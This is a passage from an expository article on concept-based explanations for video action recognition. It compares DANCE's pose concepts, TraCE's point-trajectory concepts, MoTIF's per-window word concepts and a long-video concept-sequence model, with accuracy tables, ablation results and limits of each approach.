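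In a second study, participants rated how well a concept matched the movement in the clips that activated it most. DANCE's pose concepts averaged 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the UCF-101 attributes and 2.3 for GPT-4o's descriptions. *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a team that includes several of DANCE's developers, reports a score of only 2.5 for pose concepts on a similar question. That study used clips of two people interacting and clips from Something-Something V2, where often only hands and objects are visible. A vocabulary of single-person poses is poorly suited to both kinds of clip.

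### Movements without a body

TraCE replaces the poses with paths of moving points. It uses optical flow to follow points through short stretches of video, discards weak movements and groups similar paths into concepts. A path can belong to a ball, a plate or a hand, so TraCE can represent the plate's descent even when no body is in view. On clips from Something-Something V2 with boxes drawn around the objects, 63.5% of the support for TraCE's ten strongest concepts lay on the objects people were handling, compared with 7.6% for DANCE.

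Lee, Hong and colleagues trained each model in the table five times, all on the same kind of encoder. NTU Mutual contains interactions between two people, and Chiral SSv2 is a version of Something-Something V2 in which the direction of movement matters.

| Dataset | Plain model | DANCE | TraCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTU Mutual | 99.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| Chiral SSv2 | 86.6% | 81.7% | 84.9% |
| UCF-101 | 89.8% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
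| KTH | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.8% |

The choice of concepts matters most on Chiral SSv2, where using poses lowers the score by about five points and using paths lowers it by less than two. The choice makes no difference on UCF-101, perhaps because objects and scenes are often enough to recognise its actions.

The best evidence that TraCE uses its concepts comes from an experiment on clips labelled by direction, such as "moving something down". Lee, Hong and colleagues assigned a direction to each path concept, then removed the concepts that matched the direction in the label. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 56.9%. It was 82.2% when they removed the same number of concepts for the opposite direction, and 82.1% when they removed other concepts at random. This is a stronger test than a user study because it links a concept's intended meaning to the model's answer. However, it covers only directions,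 not more complicated movements such as a backhand.

A path also doesn't identify what is moving, since a falling ball and a descending hand can follow the same line. Lee, Hong and colleagues use Grad-CAM to show which object in a clip a concept responds to, so the usual doubts about Grad-CAM maps apply to the object's location.

### Following concepts through time

DANCE and TraCE give each concept one score per clip, so their explanations don't show when the evidence appeared. *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) presents MoTIF, which is designed to keep this information. MoTIF divides a video into short windows and scores each one against a list of objects and actions. A vision-language model generates this list from training videos and their labels. MoTIF then computes attention between the windows separately for each concept, such as "bow", so a high weight between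 two windows applies only to that concept.

Users can see which concepts contributed to the label and in which windows. Separate attention maps show which other windows the model used to update a concept's score. Knab and colleagues warn against treating a peak in these maps as decisive evidence on its own.

The word list lowers accuracy when the action depends on fine movement. On UCF-101, the best version of MoTIF reached 98.4%, close to the 99.6% reached by VideoMAE V2, an ordinary video model. On Something-Something V2, the figures were 41.9% and 76.8%. The models use different encoders, so the concepts are not the only cause of the gap, but adapting one of MoTIF's encoders to the dataset raised its accuracy only from 37.3% to 44.8%. Phrases such as "hand" and "putting something down" apparently don't preserve enough of the movement to distinguish these classes.

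A list of words loses much less when the videos last minutes. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist*, published in October 2026, describes cooking videos as sequences of concept scores, with one set for every six-second segment. A transformer uses the sequence to choose among 89 recipes. Its accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 90.7% for a transformer that received the video features directly. On household activities, the accuracies were 93.5% and 94.3%. A version that averaged the scores over the video, ignoring their order, still recognised 86.0% of the recipes, so most of the evidence lay in which ingredients and steps appeared rather than when.

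The transformer in *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* mixes the concepts, so their contributions don't simply add up as they do in DANCE. The researchers instead measure a concept's importance by setting it to zero throughout the video and recording how much the probability of the correct class falls. In a video of miso soup, removing the most important concept, dissolving miso and adding it to the soup, lowered the probability by only about 0.007. The researchers suggest that the evidence is spread over several steps. The second most important concept, dissolving miso in broth, is also a near-duplicate of the first, so removing either one leaves the other in place. The researchers say that the scores don't account for interactions between concepts and don't guarantee a causal interpretation.

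### Which model the concepts explain

A bottleneck model may rely on different evidence from the classifier it replaces, even when the two are about equally accurate. On UCF-101, DANCE misclassifies 12.5% of clips and the plain model 11.6%, so they could disagree on up to 24.1% of clips if their errors never overlap. When they agree, the plain model may still recognise a tennis swing by the court while DANCE relies on the movement, because DANCE's training rewards predicting poses and using few concepts.

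DANCE leaves the encoder unchanged, so if it can predict a movement concept reliably from the encoder's output, that output contains information related to the movement. The plain model receives the same information but may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers could compute the direction that DANCE uses for the concept and measure, as in TCAV, whether the plain model's class score rises in that direction. They could then change the movement in the clips while keeping the court and the racket in view, and check whether both models respond in the same way.
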